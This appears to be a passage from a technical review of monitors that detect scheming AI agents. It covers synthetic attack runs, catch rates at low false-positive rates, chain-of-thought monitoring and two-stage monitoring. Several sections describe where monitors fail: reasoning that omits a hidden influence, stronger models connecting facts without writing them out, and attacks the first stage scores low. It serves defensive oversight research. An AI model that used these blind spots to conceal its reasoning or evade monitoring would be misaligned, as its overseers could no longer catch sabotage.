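Storf and colleagues first defined scheming as a model deceiving people about what it is doing while pursuing a goal they didn't give it. They then used language models to produce 2,000 runs, half of them attacks that fit the definition. The runs were generated in two ways. In one, a single model wrote each run in full and revised it until a second model rated it realistic enough. In the other, one model acted as the agent while another simulated the responses of its tools.

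They used these runs to choose among 15 prompts and three monitor models, again by average catch rate over FPRs from 0 to 20%. They then tested the chosen monitors on 7,500 runs in which agents had worked with real software. These runs came from five settings that the developer hadn't used, including office tasks and cloud configuration. The monitors chosen on the two kinds of invented runs averaged 87% and 85%. Prompts that ranked higher on the invented runs generally also did better on the real software.

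Monitoring is somewhat easier on the test set than in real use because the test set leaves out failed and abandoned attempts. A run counts as an attack only if a program confirmed that the agent had completed its hidden task, which excluded about half of the runs in which researchers had assigned a hidden task.

Rewriting a minimal prompt in response to errors helped on both the invented and the real-software runs. But further rewriting of the best of the 15 prompts, by people or by software, usually brought no gain on the test runs and sometimes made the monitor worse. The only clear exception was rewriting by hand on one of the two data sets. Storf and colleagues think the later changes fitted quirks of the invented runs.

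A monitor tuned on 1,000 separate runs with real software averaged 81%, no better than the monitors tuned on invented runs, so unrealistic examples can't be the whole explanation. That test used fewer settings and little tuning, so a higher average may be possible.

Fine-tuning the model didn't remove the limit either. In a pilot with Kimi K2.6, an open model, choosing the best prompt raised the average catch rate by 19 percentage points over an untuned prompt. Fine-tuning on all 2,000 invented runs brought no significant further improvement, though the pilot tried only one training configuration.

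In deliberative training, a more elaborate approach, a strong model writes a judgment for each labelled run that cites evidence, gives the best innocent and guilty explanations, and ends with a score. The developer then trains a smaller open model on the judgments that are correct and well argued. Monitors trained this way have beaten inexpensive prompted models on unfamiliar kinds of work, again measured up to a 20% FPR, but the strongest prompted models still did better. Adding labelled runs from very different settings to the training data helped transfer the most, which suggests that developers should value variety over more examples of the same kind.

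All of these results average the catch rate over a range of FPRs, most of which are too high for an audit. Under the equal-variance normal model, an average of 87% corresponds to a catch rate of a little over 60% at 1% FPR, but ties among scores from 1 to 10 could make the true figure much lower. A developer who can accept only a 1% FPR should make the final choice between prompts by comparing their catch rates at that FPR, using enough benign runs to measure it.

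### Reading the monitored model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads it may find an attacker's plan stated openly, which raises the attack's score. The reasoning can also lower the score of a benign but odd action, such as a security agent copying keys, by explaining why the agent did it. But it can raise benign scores too, as it did when agents explained why they were refusing a harmful request.

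Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons to expect the plan to appear in a model's written reasoning. The first is that models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to. The second is that hard enough tasks require it. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers for each word it writes. A series of dependent steps too long for those layers has to go through the written text, which serves as working memory.

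The second reason is more reassuring, because a model can't stop writing out its reasoning and still do the task. But it guarantees only that some of the reasoning is in the text, and the incriminating part might not be. Further training could also make the text harder to read or less honest, and new model designs might reason without words. The paper is an argument about what should happen, so it gives no catch rates.

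For reward hacking, letting monitors see the agent's reasoning seemed to help a lot in *Terminal Wrench* but little in METR's data. Storf and colleagues found that it helped when the agent stated its hidden task in its reasoning but gave no sign of it in its actions.

Many tests of this kind instruct the model to misbehave, and the instruction may show up in the model's reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) tested how much this matters by giving seven reasoning models ordinary tasks with an irrelevant detail added, such as one of two airlines having a poor labour record. In the implicit version, the user mentioned the detail in passing or the prompt contained a pattern. In the explicit version, the prompt told the model to act on it and not to say so.

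The researchers then gave GPT-5 the reasoning, told it which detail to look for, and asked whether that detail had influenced the answer. The catch rates below are for answers that the detail had changed. The FPR is for answers to prompts without the detail, where the researchers falsely told the monitor that the detail was there.

| Task | FPR | Catch rate, implicit | Catch rate, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
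| Everyday choice between two options | 0.6% | 16% | 62% |
| Numerical rating | 0.2% | 57% | 68% |
| Hard multiple-choice question | 1.9% | 19% | 60% |
| Choice of software library | 2.9% | 93% | 94% |

On two of the four tasks, the monitor missed over 80% of the implicit cases. Each row has the same FPR for both versions, so a stricter threshold can't explain the difference. The FPRs are also low, though the first comes from a single flag among 177 answers.

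The comparison changes with harder benign cases. When the detail was present but hadn't changed the everyday choice, the monitor flagged 3% of the implicit cases and 39% of the explicit ones. In many of the explicit cases, the model had discussed the instruction without following it. If the cases with an unchanged choice count as benign, d′ is about 0.9 for the implicit version and 0.6 for the explicit one. The monitor could therefore find signs of the instruction but was poor at telling whether the model had obeyed it.

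Duzan and Cooper Stickland also tested the idea that models have to write down hard reasoning. They replaced the plain detail with a chain of facts that the model had to connect before it could act on the detail. For the everyday choices that allowed this, the catch rate rose from 12% to 51%. The chains had six links for most models, but 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which could often connect six without writing anything. If stronger models can do more without writing, reading their reasoning will reveal less.

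Ordinary instructions from a developer can reduce the catch rate further. Telling the models to focus on practical factors such as price cut the implicit catch rate on everyday choices from 16% to 5%. The models mentioned the detail's influence less, even though it changed their answers almost as often as before.

Adding more monitors caught few of the missed cases. The researchers added Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other prompts for GPT-5. Counting a case as caught if any of the five monitors flagged it raised the implicit catch rate from 16% to 27% on everyday choices and from 19% to 21% on multiple-choice questions. When the reasoning doesn't mention an influence, every monitor that reads it is missing the same evidence, and averaging their scores can't supply it.

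With one of the extra prompts, GPT-5 had to quote every passage related to the detail and then judge only from the quotes. It caught 4% of the implicit everyday choices, a quarter of what it caught with the original prompt. Finding evidence first therefore doesn't guarantee a higher catch rate. However, these were yes-or-no verdicts, and the quoting prompt may have led GPT-5 to apply a stricter standard.

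Planned sabotage that takes many steps should leave more evidence in a model's reasoning, as the chains of facts did, than an irrelevant detail that sways a choice. The implicit results seem most relevant to subtler problems, such as an agent that consistently favours one supplier. For those, comparing the agent's decisions across many similar cases may give a monitor more evidence than reading the agent's explanation of any one decision.

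### A costlier monitor for the highest scores

A developer who can't afford to run a strong monitor on every output can still run it on some of them. In two-stage monitoring, a cheap monitor scores every output and passes the highest-scoring few per cent to the strong monitor. The strong monitor rescores these, and people review those it ranks highest.

If the first stage forwards a share s of benign outputs to the second, the final catch rate can't exceed the first monitor's catch rate at an FPR of s. An attack that the first monitor scores below the forwarding threshold never reaches the second stage, even if the second stage would easily have caught it.

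Suppose the first monitor has a d′ of 2 and the second a d′ of 3, and people can review 1% of benign outputs. The first monitor alone would catch 37% of attacks, and the second would catch 75% if it scored everything. The table shows what they catch together. In the last column, their scores have a correlation of 0.5 among benign outputs and among attacks, because similar things mislead both monitors.

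| Benign outputs passed on | Attacks passed on | Final catch rate, independent errors | Final catch rate, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48% | 48% | 47% |
| 5% | 64% | 63% | 61% |
| 10% | 76% | 73% | 68% |
| 20% | 88% | 80% | 73% |

When the first monitor sends 5% of outputs to the second, nearly all the misses happen at the first stage, and a better second monitor would help very little. When it sends 20%, most of the remaining misses happen at the second stage if the two monitors' errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the pair catches more than the second monitor would alone, because both monitors have to wrongly flag a benign output before it reaches a reviewer.

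Claude Opus 4 costs 50 times as much as GPT-4.1-mini. If attacks are rare, running GPT-4.1-mini on every output and rescoring 5% of them with Claude Opus 4 would cost about 3.5 times as much as running GPT-4.1-mini alone, or 7% as much as running Claude Opus 4 on everything.

The two stages need different tests. The first stage needs a high catch rate at the loose FPR it uses to pass outputs to the second, so a partial AUC up to 20% FPR suits it better than it suits a final monitor. The second stage has to separate attacks from the benign outputs that the first stage flagged, such as the security team's work, so testing it on ordinary benign outputs would overstate its performance.

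Calibrating the second stage also takes a lot of data, even though that stage reviews few outputs. If the first stage sends 5% of benign outputs to the second, the second can flag only a fifth of those to keep the overall FPR at 1%. Collecting 300 benign outputs that reach the second stage means scoring about 6,000 with the first.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest using several cheap monitors with hints as a first stage, but they didn't test such a system. Their closest experiment used different models for the two passes of extract-and-evaluate, with hints in both. They measured the catch rates at a 5% false-positive rate on the smaller set of 400 runs.

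| Extractor | Evaluator | AUC | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.68 | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.71 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | 0.79 | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | Qwen3.6-Flash | 0.81 | 51% |

Upgrading only the evaluator gave 28 of the 33 percentage points gained by upgrading both. With GPT-5.4-mini as the stronger model, it gave 17 of 25. The evaluator reads only the selected steps, so using a better model there costs little.

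The experiment probably overstates how well two-stage monitoring works, though. The weaker model chose which steps the stronger one would read, but the stronger one still scored every run. A first stage that discards whole runs would also miss any attack the weaker model scored low, and at a 5% FPR, GPT-4.1-mini scored most attacks below the threshold.
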